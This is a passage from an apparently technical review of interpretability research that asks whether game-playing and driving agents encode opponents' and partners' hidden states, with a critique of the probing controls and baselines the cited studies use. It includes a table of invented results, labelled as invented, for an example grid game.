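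Some of the questions concern only the agent itself, such as whether it is carrying the flag or will soon enter the opponents' base. Another is whether the agent has recently seen its teammate, which involves another player but is still about what the agent has seen. Others concern who is carrying a flag, such as whether the teammate holds the opponents' flag or an opponent holds the agent's. Who holds a flag matters a great deal for winning, but it is part of the current state of play. Probing for the route an opponent planned to take would test opponent modelling more directly.

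Jaderberg and colleagues single out the probe's accuracy on the feature "both flags are stray", meaning that both flags have been dropped away from their bases. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random moment when the feature is true higher than a random moment when it is false. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 91% for their best agent and 70% for a weaker agent trained by playing against copies of itself. They also probed an untrained network with the best agent's architecture, the control that the landmark study lacked.

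The network could get information about the flags in at least two easy ways. The first was from the screen, which displays the status of the flags as well as the view ahead. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which pixels affected one neuron that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. At first the neuron was sensitive to the pixels showing the flag carrier. A few steps later, after somebody had tagged the carrier and the flag had returned to base, it was sensitive to the pixels of the on-screen display.

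The second route is the reward, since the network receives its previous reward as an input. For the best agents, training began with a separate reward or penalty for each of 13 events, including a teammate or an opponent picking up a flag. A change in this input could therefore indicate that a teammate had just taken the flag. The weaker agent used the game's standard points, which give zero for both events. Some of the difference between the two agents' knowledge may therefore come from their inputs rather than from how well they understood the game.

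Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that track a feature. They recorded 100 games and counted a neuron as "distinctly selective" if a single threshold on its activation classified the feature correctly more than 97% of the time. One such neuron was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information could be decoded from many neurons together after 45,000 training games, but it became concentrated in one neuron only at around 200,000. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an account of the version published in *Science*, mentions another neuron that activates when the agent's own flag is taken. The 97% threshold is less demanding for rare situations. If a teammate holds the flag 4% of the time, a neuron that never activates would be right 96% of the time.

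A neuron becoming so specialised during training suggests that the information is useful. Forcing the teammate neuron on or off during a game would test this by showing whether the agent stops going for the flag or moves to protect the carrier, but Jaderberg and colleagues report no such test. They showed that the agents could play well alongside human teammates they had never met, but did not link that success to the features they decoded. The study establishes that many facts about other players are present in the network. This information is probably also explicit, since a linear probe would struggle to find a flag carrier in raw pixels, but its explicitness may mostly result from good vision.

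### Cards

Private cards should provide a cleaner test than destinations or flags. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. In this form of poker, each player combines two private cards with up to five face-up cards on the board. The network received the hands as text and learned to fill in missing parts. It never played for chips, so its "actions" are only predictions of what a recorded player did.

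In the study by Kamel and colleagues, a linear probe identified hand rank, the category of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pair, with about 80% accuracy. A two-layer probe reached about 98%. The probes usually had to choose among only four categories, because straights and flushes were too rare in the data. But hand rank depends only on one player's cards and the board, and the format records both in the text. The study mentions hiding the other players' cards only for its second experiment. The probes therefore show that a small classifier can work out the category of the visible cards from the network's activations. Since the two-layer probe did so well on the first layer, it may have done much of the classification itself.

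In the second experiment, Kamel and colleagues hid every private card except player one's and trained a two-layer probe to predict that player's equity, or chance of winning. The correlation between predicted and simulated equity was 0.59, so the probe accounted for about 35% of the variation. Although the opponents' cards were now hidden, the probe could do well without any information about them, by recovering the strength of player one's own cards. A pair of aces, for example, has a high chance of winning against almost any hand. To show that the network had inferred something about the opponents, the researchers would need to compare hands with the same visible cards but different betting.

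Their data would have allowed other tests. They gave each simulated player a random style, including how often it bluffed and how readily it called, and a probe for opponent modelling should target latent variables like these.

In an appendix, Kamel and colleagues explain why they expect the network to form beliefs about hidden cards. A good prediction of the next piece of text averages over the possible hidden states $z$, weighted by how likely each is given the history $h_t$:

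$$p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, h_t)\, p(z \mid h_t).$$

The last factor is a belief, so a network that predicts bets and revealed cards as well as possible must behave as if it had one. Kamel and colleagues also argue that linear probes should be able to find the belief because predictions are a linear function of it. But that follows only if the network stores the belief linearly in its activations. Their results give little support for this assumption, since the two-layer probe clearly beat the linear one.

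In the appendix, Kamel and colleagues also list "causal edits along probe directions" as part of their research programme and state that such edits should change the predicted actions. They report no results from any edit or from probing for an opponent's possible hands. The paper provides good evidence that the network encodes the strength of a visible hand, but it does not show that the network encodes beliefs about another player's cards.

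In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) decoded an opponent's hidden cards in Indian Rummy. Two players hold 13 cards each and try to arrange them into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the face-up card from the open pile or an unknown card from the deck, then discards one face-up. Mohan trained a network to play the game and fitted a linear probe to predict which cards the opponent held. The probe's AUC was 3.4 percentage points higher than that of a card-counting baseline, which tracks the cards still unaccounted for. The probe's 13 most likely guesses also included a larger share of the opponent's cards, by 9.9 percentage points.

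The opponent's hand is private, and the probe recovered more of it than counting cards would. Mohan concludes that the network implicitly models the hand. But the network's input already lists every card the opponent has discarded and every card it has taken from the open pile, and the baseline doesn't use these lists to infer the hand. If the opponent picked up the seven of hearts and hasn't discarded it, that card is in its hand. A linear probe can compute this by subtracting one list from the other. The result therefore establishes that the information is present, but a probe trained directly on the network's 527 input numbers would be a fairer baseline for explicitness.

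Mohan's agent may have had some reason to encode the opponent's hand. Before reinforcement learning, it learned to imitate a program that tracks its opponent's draws and discards using hand-written rules. The finished agent won 53.9% of its games against that program, which shows that it plays well. But it also has detailed information about its own progress towards sequences and sets, so it could have won by building its own hand faster, without using what it encoded about its opponent's.

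### Future positions and the agent's own plan

A driver has to anticipate what other road users will do, even though they aren't opponents. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of driving model: one that imitates recorded human driving, one trained by reinforcement learning, and an existing model called SMART that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres across, and trained linear probes to predict which square a neighbouring vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

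Unlike the card studies, this one compared every probe with a linear probe on the raw input. Probes on the reinforcement-learning model were more accurate than those on the imitation model, but so were probes on its raw input. Jeon and colleagues suggest that traffic is easier to predict when the agents in it were trained together. Accuracy alone would have made the network seem responsible for the difference.

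The advantage over the raw input was real but small. For the imitation model trained on the full 80,000 scenes, it was about six percentage points at one second and less than two at four seconds. The measure here is the F1 score, which combines how many of a probe's predictions are right with how many true cases it finds, averaged so that rare squares count as much as common ones. The imitation model's overall score stayed below 10%, whereas probes for the car's own future position exceeded 50%. For the reinforcement-learning model trained on 10,000 scenes, the probe at four seconds did slightly worse than the raw input. So explicitness holds for the near future and fades after that. (How much was hidden in the first place is not entirely clear, because Jeon and colleagues' list of inputs includes the goal coordinates of the surrounding vehicles.)

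In the imitation model, information about other vehicles was easier to decode from an earlier layer than from a later one. With enough training data, the car's own position one second ahead was easier to decode from the later layer. The landmark and poker networks also encoded the probed variables most clearly in their early layers. A network that uses information about others to form a plan would show this pattern, but so would one that gradually discards input details it doesn't need.

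Jeon and colleagues then used the probes to study the models' collisions. For the last four seconds before each simulated collision, they compared the probe's probability that another vehicle was in each square with the average over whole episodes. If the imitation model had anticipated the collision, the probability close to the car should have risen early. It rose clearly only in the final second, which Jeon and colleagues consider too late to avoid a crash. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, though it had far fewer collisions to study.

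This goes further than average accuracy because it shows that the decoded predictions were poor when the car most needed them. A model can score well overall by predicting vehicles that drive straight ahead and never come near the car. But a link between late predictions and collisions doesn't establish that one caused the other. A vehicle that swerves suddenly is hard to predict and to avoid, even for a driver who reacts perfectly. The other vehicle is also close in the last second before a collision, so a probe that only tracked its visible position would show the same late rise. Comparing the collisions with near misses that began in the same way would help separate these explanations.

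In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles from the scene. The imitation and reinforcement-learning models then drove off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should be easier on an empty road. Other vehicles clearly influenced what these models did, but the influence was partly spurious, perhaps because the training data contained few empty roads. An agent's actions can therefore depend on other agents without being a sensible response to them.

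Finally, Jeon and colleagues edited the activations. They took the internal features $g_o$ of one neighbouring vehicle and added the probe's weight vectors for a chosen future position $l$:

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_l^{s},$$

where $S$ is the set of future times, $w_l^s$ is the weight vector for position $l$ at time $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. In some cases they moved the neighbour's predicted path into the car's own, to see whether the car's plan would change to avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, to see whether the plan would improve. The edits succeeded in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model and 40 of 64 for SMART. Correcting a wrong prediction was the rarer test, and it worked in 8 of 16, 5 of 5 and 7 of 13 cases respectively.

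This intervention is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that information about others has some effect inside the network. But Jeon and colleagues measured the car's plan with a second probe on a later layer, not by what the car did. Their edits changed a decodable plan, which may not determine the steering and acceleration. It is also unclear how many of the changes depended on the content of the edit. In a few illustrated cases they inserted a random prediction instead, which sometimes left the plan unchanged and in one case made it zigzag. A success rate for random edits across all the cases would show how often the plan changes because of the edit's content, and letting the edited network drive would show whether the edits affect the car's actions.

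## Controls that rule out observable game state and the probe's own learning

Mohan's card-counting baseline ignored cards that the opponent had picked up in full view, and the landmark study had no untrained network for comparison. With gaps like these, a probe may have learned the answer from its own training labels or decoded visible information that correlates with the answer, and each possibility needs a different control.

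### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the probe's own learning. They used probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. Their control task keeps the sentences and the activations but replaces the labels:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, roughly in proportion to how often each label occurs.
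2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same type on these labels and test it on other sentences.

ELMo can't have encoded these labels, because nobody had invented them when it was trained. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word from its activations and memorising the label that goes with it. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

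$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}} .$$

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large one could also memorise arbitrary labels for most words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder. Dropout, a popular way of restraining a probe by switching off random units during training, did not help these probes. Belinkov describes an alternative called minimum description length probing, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations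 and so accounts for the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that a control task doesn't isolate the probe's own learning, because accuracy also depends on the activations the probe receives. They ran a similar control task on the language model GPT-2, first with its trained weights and then with random ones. A linear probe's control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a two-layer probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. Control accuracy therefore measures how easily a particular probe can memorise the control task's labels from particular activations.

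Control accuracy is therefore not a fixed property of the probe, but comparing the real and control tasks on the same activations still makes sense. The linear probe did 41 points better on real parts of speech than on random labels with the trained GPT-2, but only three points better with the reset network, as one would hope from a network that has learned nothing.

### Why random labels leave a visible correlate untouched

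Suppose a pursuer in a grid game usually chases the nearest player, and the agent's activations include every player's distance from the pursuer. A linear probe for the pursuer's target will do well. A control task assigns a random target to each starting layout, and a probe trained on it will do badly because it would have to memorise an arbitrary answer for each layout. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, will be high even though the first probe has found only distances that the agent could see.

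High selectivity shows that the real labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, but not whether the network inferred that pattern or copied it from the input. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model was trained on test questions, therefore requires a second control besides random labels. It compares the probe with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the sets of questions.

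Control tasks are also hard to apply to games. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A probe benefits from memorising random labels only if the labelled items recur in the test data, as words do. In a large game, few positions recur. If each game gets its own random label and the test uses new games, even a powerful probe will score at chance.

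Shuffling labels between whole games is still useful for other checks. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels to check that a probe's score doesn't come from the balance of the labels or the fitting procedure alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles complete sequences of labels, which suits agents with memory because a pursuer's target normally stays the same from one step to the next. If steps from the same game were in both the training and the test data, a probe could learn features that identify the game and use them to predict its shuffled label, which would raise the control's accuracy above chance.

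### Baselines that receive what the agent saw

The direct test for a visible correlate is an observation baseline, such as the one Sobotka and colleagues trained on the game record. The baseline should be a predictor of the same class as the probe, fitted on the same games. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calls such a baseline a floor and applies it to several well-known probing results.

One of these concerned a network trained on move lists from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was 74% accurate. Garg's baseline, which recorded who had placed each disc but ignored flips, scored 80%, so the probe's result is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, the baseline scored 81% and a linear probe 99%. The network did track flips,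 but relative to the player whose turn it was. For opponent modelling, a label such as "the opponent is after me" may therefore work where "the opponent is after player 2" fails.

A baseline can also be too weak. The landmark study's linear baseline received only coordinates, so it couldn't test the closest-landmark explanation. A second baseline that also received the distances would have tested it. When no single baseline is clearly right, Garg recommends reporting a nested series of them, each with more information than the last.

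An agent with memory needs a baseline that receives the whole history. Otherwise, any trace of earlier moves in the agent's activations will look like inference. But a long history can contain far more numbers than the hidden state, so the baseline may overfit and score too low, making the probe look better by comparison. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the baseline more training data or a compact summary of the history, such as the change in each player's distance from the opponent.

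Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can also miss useful information, because a network may work out a fact about the opponent while discarding details that the baseline still has, and so score lower overall. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by training one probe on the baseline and the activations together and another on the baseline alone. The difference between their scores is what the activations add. In RoBERTa, a language model, the ordinary comparison suggested that part-of-speech information decays in later layers. The conditional comparison showed that only the information already available in the input layer decays, while the rest persists into deeper layers.

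### Why conditioning on the full history leaves nothing

What these baselines aim at is a conditional mutual information,

$$I(Z; H \mid O),$$

where $Z$ is the latent variable, $H$ the activations and $O$ whatever the baseline receives. It is the number of bits that the activations add about $Z$ for an observer who already has $O$. Pimentel and colleagues arrive at a quantity of this kind by comparing activations with a "control function" of them, such as one that keeps only the identity of the word. The comparison can leave little to explain. In only five of the eleven languages they tested did BERT give a higher estimate than the control for information about parts of speech.

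Let $O$ be the current observation of an agent with memory. Two games can have the same $O$ but different histories, so $H$ can differ between them and $I(Z;H \mid O)$ can be positive. A positive value means that the agent has retained something relevant about the past. In a feed-forward network, $O$ fixes the activations, so the value is zero.

Now let $O$ be the full history $\eta$. Since $H = f(\eta)$, the activations tell an observer who has $\eta$ nothing new:

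$$p(z \mid \eta, h) = p(z \mid \eta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(Z; H \mid \eta) = 0 .$$

An agent's activations can't contain more information about its opponent than its history does, even with random noise in the network that is independent of the opponent. So no agent could pass a test that required more, however well it modelled its opponent.

The remaining question is whether the network has made the latent variable easier to extract. Hewitt and colleagues extend the usable information defined by Xu and colleagues to this case:

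$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Z \mid \eta) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid \eta) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid \eta, H) .$$

With a linear family $\mathcal V$, this quantity is positive when the activations contain a nonlinear combination of past events that helps a linear predictor. With an unrestricted family, it would again be zero, because the predictor could compute that combination from the history.

### Untrained networks

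A probe may beat the history baseline because of the network's architecture rather than its training. Probing an untrained network with the same architecture controls for this.

Probes can score well even on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on it, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could decode the sentiment of film reviews from a randomly initialised BERT with better than trivial accuracy.

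That paper recommends testing findings against randomised networks, and also lists subtler controls, such as resetting a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy. A copy from early in training would help show when the information became accessible. In a game, the comparison network should receive the observations recorded from the trained agent's games. If it played its own games, it would move more or less at random and its opponents would respond differently, so the two probing tasks would differ.

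### Shuffling labels within a visible state

Researchers can also alter the labels to preserve only the suspected correlate. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give a good example in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, although their study involves no opponents. They took activations from each point in a language model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes on the activations to predict whether the resulting answer would be correct. The average AUC over 25 tasks was 84% for one model and 80% for another.

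They already knew that insertions from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe that recovered only the position could beat chance. They trained two kinds of control probe to test this. One used a fixed random label for each position, much like Hewitt and Liang's labels for words, and reached an AUC of about 60%. The other used the real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position. Each position kept its exact success rate, so this probe could still learn how success varied with position, but it reached only 55% for the first model and 53% for the second. The real probes did 28 and 26 points better on average. All 50 did better, though the weakest did so by only four points.

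They also kept activations from the same question on the same side of the split between training and test data, since activations from the same piece of reasoning are strongly correlated. But this control rules out only position. Insertions probably succeed more often for easy questions, so a probe that detected easy questions would pass. Ruling that out would require shuffling within questions.

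In a game, the equivalent of position is the visible state. Researchers would group moments from different games in which the agent's current view is identical, and shuffle the opponent's targets within each group. A probe trained and tested on the shuffled targets can still use whatever the current view reveals about the target. If a probe trained and tested on the real targets does better, the agent's activations carry information from earlier in the game. Both probes use the same activations, so the comparison doesn't depend on how observations are presented to a baseline.

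The two scores must agree for a feed-forward network, apart from sampling error, because moments with the same view have the same activations. They must also agree for any deterministic agent if the moments in each group share a full history, which is the case where the equation above gives zero. Exact matches are rare in large games, so researchers would have to group similar positions. Visible differences within a group could then account for some of the real probe's advantage.

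### Opponents that the probe has not met

A probe can pass all these controls by relying on habits of the opponents in its training data. Researchers can check for this by fitting the probe on games against some types of opponent and applying it, without refitting, to games against other types. This is stricter than using new episodes with familiar kinds of partner, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did. It tests whether the agent's own computation extends to unfamiliar opponents only if those opponents are new to the agent as well as to the probe.

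The baseline has to be tested on the same data as the probe. Garg reanalysed probes for whether a language model represents a statement as true. On statements comparing two numbers, a baseline that used only fragments of the text was right 97–99% of the time, so a high probe score there was little evidence that the model represented truth. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on translations from Spanish, the baseline fell to 49% while the probes reached 97%, so the activations still indicated the answer when the wording no longer did.

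A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the new opponents may reveal less, like the Kuhn poker opponent that always bets. Garg therefore also estimates a ceiling, the best score possible with the full input, and reports how much of the gap between floor and ceiling the probe recovers. In a statistical task with a hidden variable, a change in the data reduced a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the gap recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the network had become worse at encoding the variable.

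### A control set for a pursuer's hidden target

In an example game, an agent and a teammate collect food on a grid while a pursuer hunts one of them. The game picks the target at random, and the agent sees everyone's position but is never told who the target is. Three quarters of pursuers head straight for the target. The rest are decoys that wait for one move and then approach the wrong player until the twelfth move. The agent has a recurrent memory, and after the tenth move a linear probe on its hidden state predicts whether the target is the agent or the teammate.

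A simple baseline guesses that the target is the closer player. If the pursuer has ended up closer to the player it is approaching in 80% of games, this guess is right with probability $0.8 \cdot 0.75 + 0.2 \cdot 0.25 = 0.65$. A logistic regression on the history of distances can reach 75% by learning that pursuers approach their targets. It can't learn that an initial wait reverses the meaning of an approach, because that requires combining the wait and the approach nonlinearly. The full history determines the target, so a two-layer predictor could reach the ceiling of 100% from the history alone. The probe should therefore be linear.

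The five agents in the table and their results are invented. The new pursuers, which neither the agent nor the probe has encountered, include decoys that wait on their fourth move instead of their first.

| Invented accuracy (%) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the agent | 65 | 75 | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| Probe, labels shuffled between whole games | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear baseline, current view with distances | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
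| Probe, labels shuffled within the same view | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Linear baseline, full history with distances | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Probe on an untrained network of the same shape | 64 | 70 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| Probe on the agent, new pursuers | 65 | 75 | 77 | 76 | 91 |
| History baseline, new pursuers | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The current view explains all of Agent A's score. That score is far above the 50% for labels shuffled between games, so a study with no other control might report it as a success. Agent B's probe does ten points better than with labels shuffled within the same view, so the agent retains something about the pursuer's earlier movement. Training also seems to have improved that memory a little. The target is no easier to find from Agent B's activations than from a plain record of distances, so there is no sign of further inference.

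Agent C beats the history baseline, but so does the untrained network, so the advantage comes from the architecture. Training made the target more accessible in agent D, but the advantage almost disappears with new pursuers, which suggests that the network learned to recognise a missing first move rather than decoys in general. Only agent E's results support the claim that the network learned to compute the target in a way that extends to unfamiliar pursuers.

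Researchers should also report the decoy games separately. The history baseline is wrong about all the familiar decoys. If the probe on agent E makes no mistakes about direct pursuers, its 93% accuracy means it is right about 72% of these decoys.

Even agent E might not use the target to choose its moves. Many reinforcement-learning networks have two outputs, one that scores the available actions and another, used only to guide training, that estimates future reward. A hunted agent can expect less reward, so training would favour computing the target for the reward estimate whether or not the action scores depend on it. The probe would score the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require intervening on the activations.

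## Comparing agents that need the information with agents that do not

If training made a network represent a partner's speed because knowing it increases reward, then a network that could earn just as much without knowing it should represent it less well. To test this, researchers can train two agents that differ only in whether knowing the partner's speed helps them earn reward, and run the same probe on both. Information that can be inferred from visible positions, or that any network with the same architecture would retain, should appear in both agents, so only the difference between them is evidence that the network represents speed because it is useful.

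The two agents have to differ only in whether they need the information. For their tense experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had only about 70,000 past-tense training examples out of 393,000, so they cut the ordinary training set to the same size before comparing the networks. With artificial data, they found that networks with smaller hidden layers encoded less irrelevant information while doing the task equally well. An agent with spare capacity may retain facts about its partner whether or not it needs them, so the comparison could miss a difference in need.

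This comparison has worked in a task without other players. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained blind agents to walk to a given point in simulated houses. These agents knew the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, but could discover a wall only by bumping into it. A decoder recovered a map of the open floor from their final memory. On average, the area shared by the decoded and true maps was 32.5% of the area they covered together. Other agents also had a depth camera, but Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map in those agents' memory. The researchers suspect that sight made simpler solutions available.

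As a control, an untrained network was moved along each trained agent's path, and its memory gave an overlap of only 12.5%. Both networks received the same history, so the difference must come from what the trained network had learned to retain. Comparisons of agents trained with partners need the same control, since an agent that plays its own games may encode more about its partner simply because it saw more.

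### Partners that are fast at one job and slow at another

Mon-Williams and colleagues used Overcooked-AI to vary how much a recurrent agent gains from knowing its partner. Each partner has one cooldown (the number of timesteps between its actions) for preparing ingredients and another for serving. During training, the researchers drew the cooldowns from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The agent doesn't receive these numbers, but it has an extra action that sets which subtask its partner works on. A partner with a cooldown of 1 for ingredients and 9 for serving is nearly useless at serving, so the agent does better if it quickly finds out which kind of partner it has.

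They probed agents from three training conditions:

| Partners in training | Agent sets the partner's subtask | Probe accuracy for partner speed |
|---|---|---|
| Many different speeds | Yes | Highest |
| One partner throughout | Yes | Middle |
| Many different speeds | No | Lowest |

The probes used hidden states from episodes with 46 partners in five kitchens. Mon-Williams and colleagues list test cooldowns of 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10, which make only 25 pairs, so some partners must have had other speeds, perhaps including ones from training. Probe accuracy rose in all three conditions as the agents saw more of their partners.

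The single-partner agent had trained with one partner whose speeds never changed, so it had nothing to gain from telling partners apart. Yet the rise shows that a probe could recover something about other partners' speeds from its hidden state. Someone who studied only this agent might have reported that it modelled its partners.

More surprisingly, the agent with no control over its partner came last, below even the agent that had only ever met one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that control over the partner's work creates the pressure to model the partner. But the agents also differed in what they saw, because when the agent had no control, the researchers switched the partner from one subtask to the other halfway through. Until then, the agent had no evidence about the partner's speed at the second subtask. Missing evidence is probably not the whole explanation,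 since the agent had seen the partner do both subtasks by the end, and a two-dimensional plot of hidden states from the last 50 timesteps still showed the least structure for this agent.

The probe may also be picking up the agent's own decisions. An agent that keeps each partner on the subtask that partner does faster may hold this choice in memory, whereas an agent without control makes no such choice. The choice alone reveals which of the partner's two speeds is greater. If the probe succeeds this way, the agent with control must still have told its partners apart, but it need not have stored an estimate of their speeds. Feeding all three networks the same recorded episodes would at least give them the same evidence.

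An agent without control over its partner also has some need for this information, because if it knows the partner serves slowly, it can do the serving itself. In an appendix, Mon-Williams and colleagues report that when they made their agent faster than its usual cooldown of 2, it learned a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. Probing this faster agent might have given a cleaner comparison, because it could meet the same partners and have the same control over them but would have little use for their speeds. They do not report doing so. They also trained each policy five times per kitchen and kept the best, so their comparison rests on one network per condition in each of the five kitchens.

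The agents' behaviour fits the probe results. With new partners, the agent from the first condition made more soup than the single-partner agent or a feed-forward network, and its partners spent more time on the subtask they were faster at. In a separate experiment, an agent trained with partners that sometimes changed speed mid-episode. In the test, a partner that began fast at ingredients and slow at serving became slow at ingredients and fast at serving at step 300 of 600. Soup production fell and then recovered in all three kitchens tested, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent's hidden states shifted towards those from episodes in which the partner had been a fast server from the start.

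The agent could produce the same recovery with a simpler rule, by giving its partner the other job whenever the partner has stood idle for a few steps. This rule needs only a short memory and no lasting estimate of either speed. The agent's hidden states would probably shift under this rule too, because the partner's visible behaviour has changed.

### What the Overcooked experiments leave untested

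The higher probe accuracy in the first condition suggests that information about speed was useful during training, but it doesn't show that the agent relies on this information when it assigns a particular job. Training might have favoured the information only because it helps to predict future reward. The condition without control is evidence against that being the full explanation. A fast partner raises expected reward whether or not the agent directs it, yet the speeds were hardest to decode in that condition.

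Mon-Williams and colleagues varied the partners, the agents' inputs and the training conditions, but they did not edit, erase or transplant hidden states, so they did not test whether the agent's choices depend on the information the probe decodes. A probe can decode information that the agent hardly uses, as in at least one informal experiment, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, where a probe recovered a partner's goal well but adding the probe's direction to the activations barely changed the agent's behaviour.

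They propose a transplant as future work, in which an agent starts an episode with the final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner, to see whether it adapts faster. Wijmans and colleagues had done something similar with their navigators, giving a second blind agent the first one's final memory and sending it to the same goal. Its paths were 13 percentage points more efficient than with an empty memory or one from the untrained network, and it left out the first agent's detours. But they had trained the second agent to work with such memories, so the result shows that the memory contained useful information without showing that the first agent used it. In Overcooked, a mismatched transplant would be better evidence of use. If an agent is given the memory from an episode with a fast server, then meets a slow one and at first keeps that partner on serving, the memory is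 influencing the choice.

### Agents that could not see their partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained blind versions of their agents, which observed only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. The agents' partners prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. The researchers tested the agents with six new partners, whose rates of random action ranged from 0 to 100%. The blind recurrent agent trained with diverse partners made an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a feed-forward network.

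The lowest score is little evidence about partner modelling, because a blind agent without memory can't keep track of what is in the pot, whoever its partner is. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, but the better agent may have learned a routine that works with both reliable and erratic partners, such as always fetching some ingredients itself. Mon-Williams and colleagues expected the agent to do more of the work when its partner was incompetent. That would rule out a fixed routine, but an average over all six partners can't show whether it happened. They conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but they report no probes of these agents.

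### The Prediction Game

Good scores can be misleading even in a game whose only objective is to predict other players. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, designed such a game for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Four agents form a ring, and each sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what each of the others will choose. All four share a reward for correct predictions.

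They trained recurrent and feed-forward agents, and blind versions of both that received no observations, not even their own past actions. Then they replaced two of the four agents in each trained team with partners that followed fixed policies.

| Agents | Score with the trained team | Score with two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
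| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A feed-forward network whose input never changes always gives the same action probabilities. A team of these networks can score 9.23 only if each agent chooses nearly the same action every time and the others have learned which action that is. This is a convention, and the sighted agents had settled on one too. Tessera and colleagues found little mutual information between the sighted agents' actions and either their observations or their memory. A probe for a teammate's next action would have scored very well on any of these agents, because a constant guess is enough.

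With two partners replaced, the sighted agents did about as badly as the blind ones, even though they could watch their neighbours' moves. The remaining score of 4 to 5 may not be a sign of partial modelling, because the two original agents could still predict each other. The landmark agents that relied on their partners' favourite landmarks failed in a similar way.

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch with two partners that cycle through their actions. At step $t$, partner $i$ plays

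$$a^i(t) = \left( (i \bmod A) + \left\lfloor \frac{t}{k_i} \right\rfloor + \phi_i \right) \bmod A ,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $k_i$ is how many times the partner repeats each action, and $\phi_i$ is an offset drawn at random for every episode. With four actions, $k_0 = 3$ and $\phi_0 = 1$, partner 0 plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and so on. An agent without memory sees this partner's last action but not how often the partner has repeated it. Its best guess is "the same again", which is right two times in three. An agent with memory can count the repeats and predict the changes as well, whereas a blind agent has no way to learn the offset.

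The results followed this pattern. Recurrent agents learned to predict the cycling partners, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The mutual information between observations and actions rose well above its earlier level, as did that between memory and actions. The architectures had not changed, so the first teams had ignored their observations because they had no need of them, not because the networks were incapable of using them. (The low mutual information in those teams is not independent evidence of this. Mutual information can't exceed the variability of the actions, and agents that always do the same thing have almost none.)

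### Removing the need to infer an opponent's strategy

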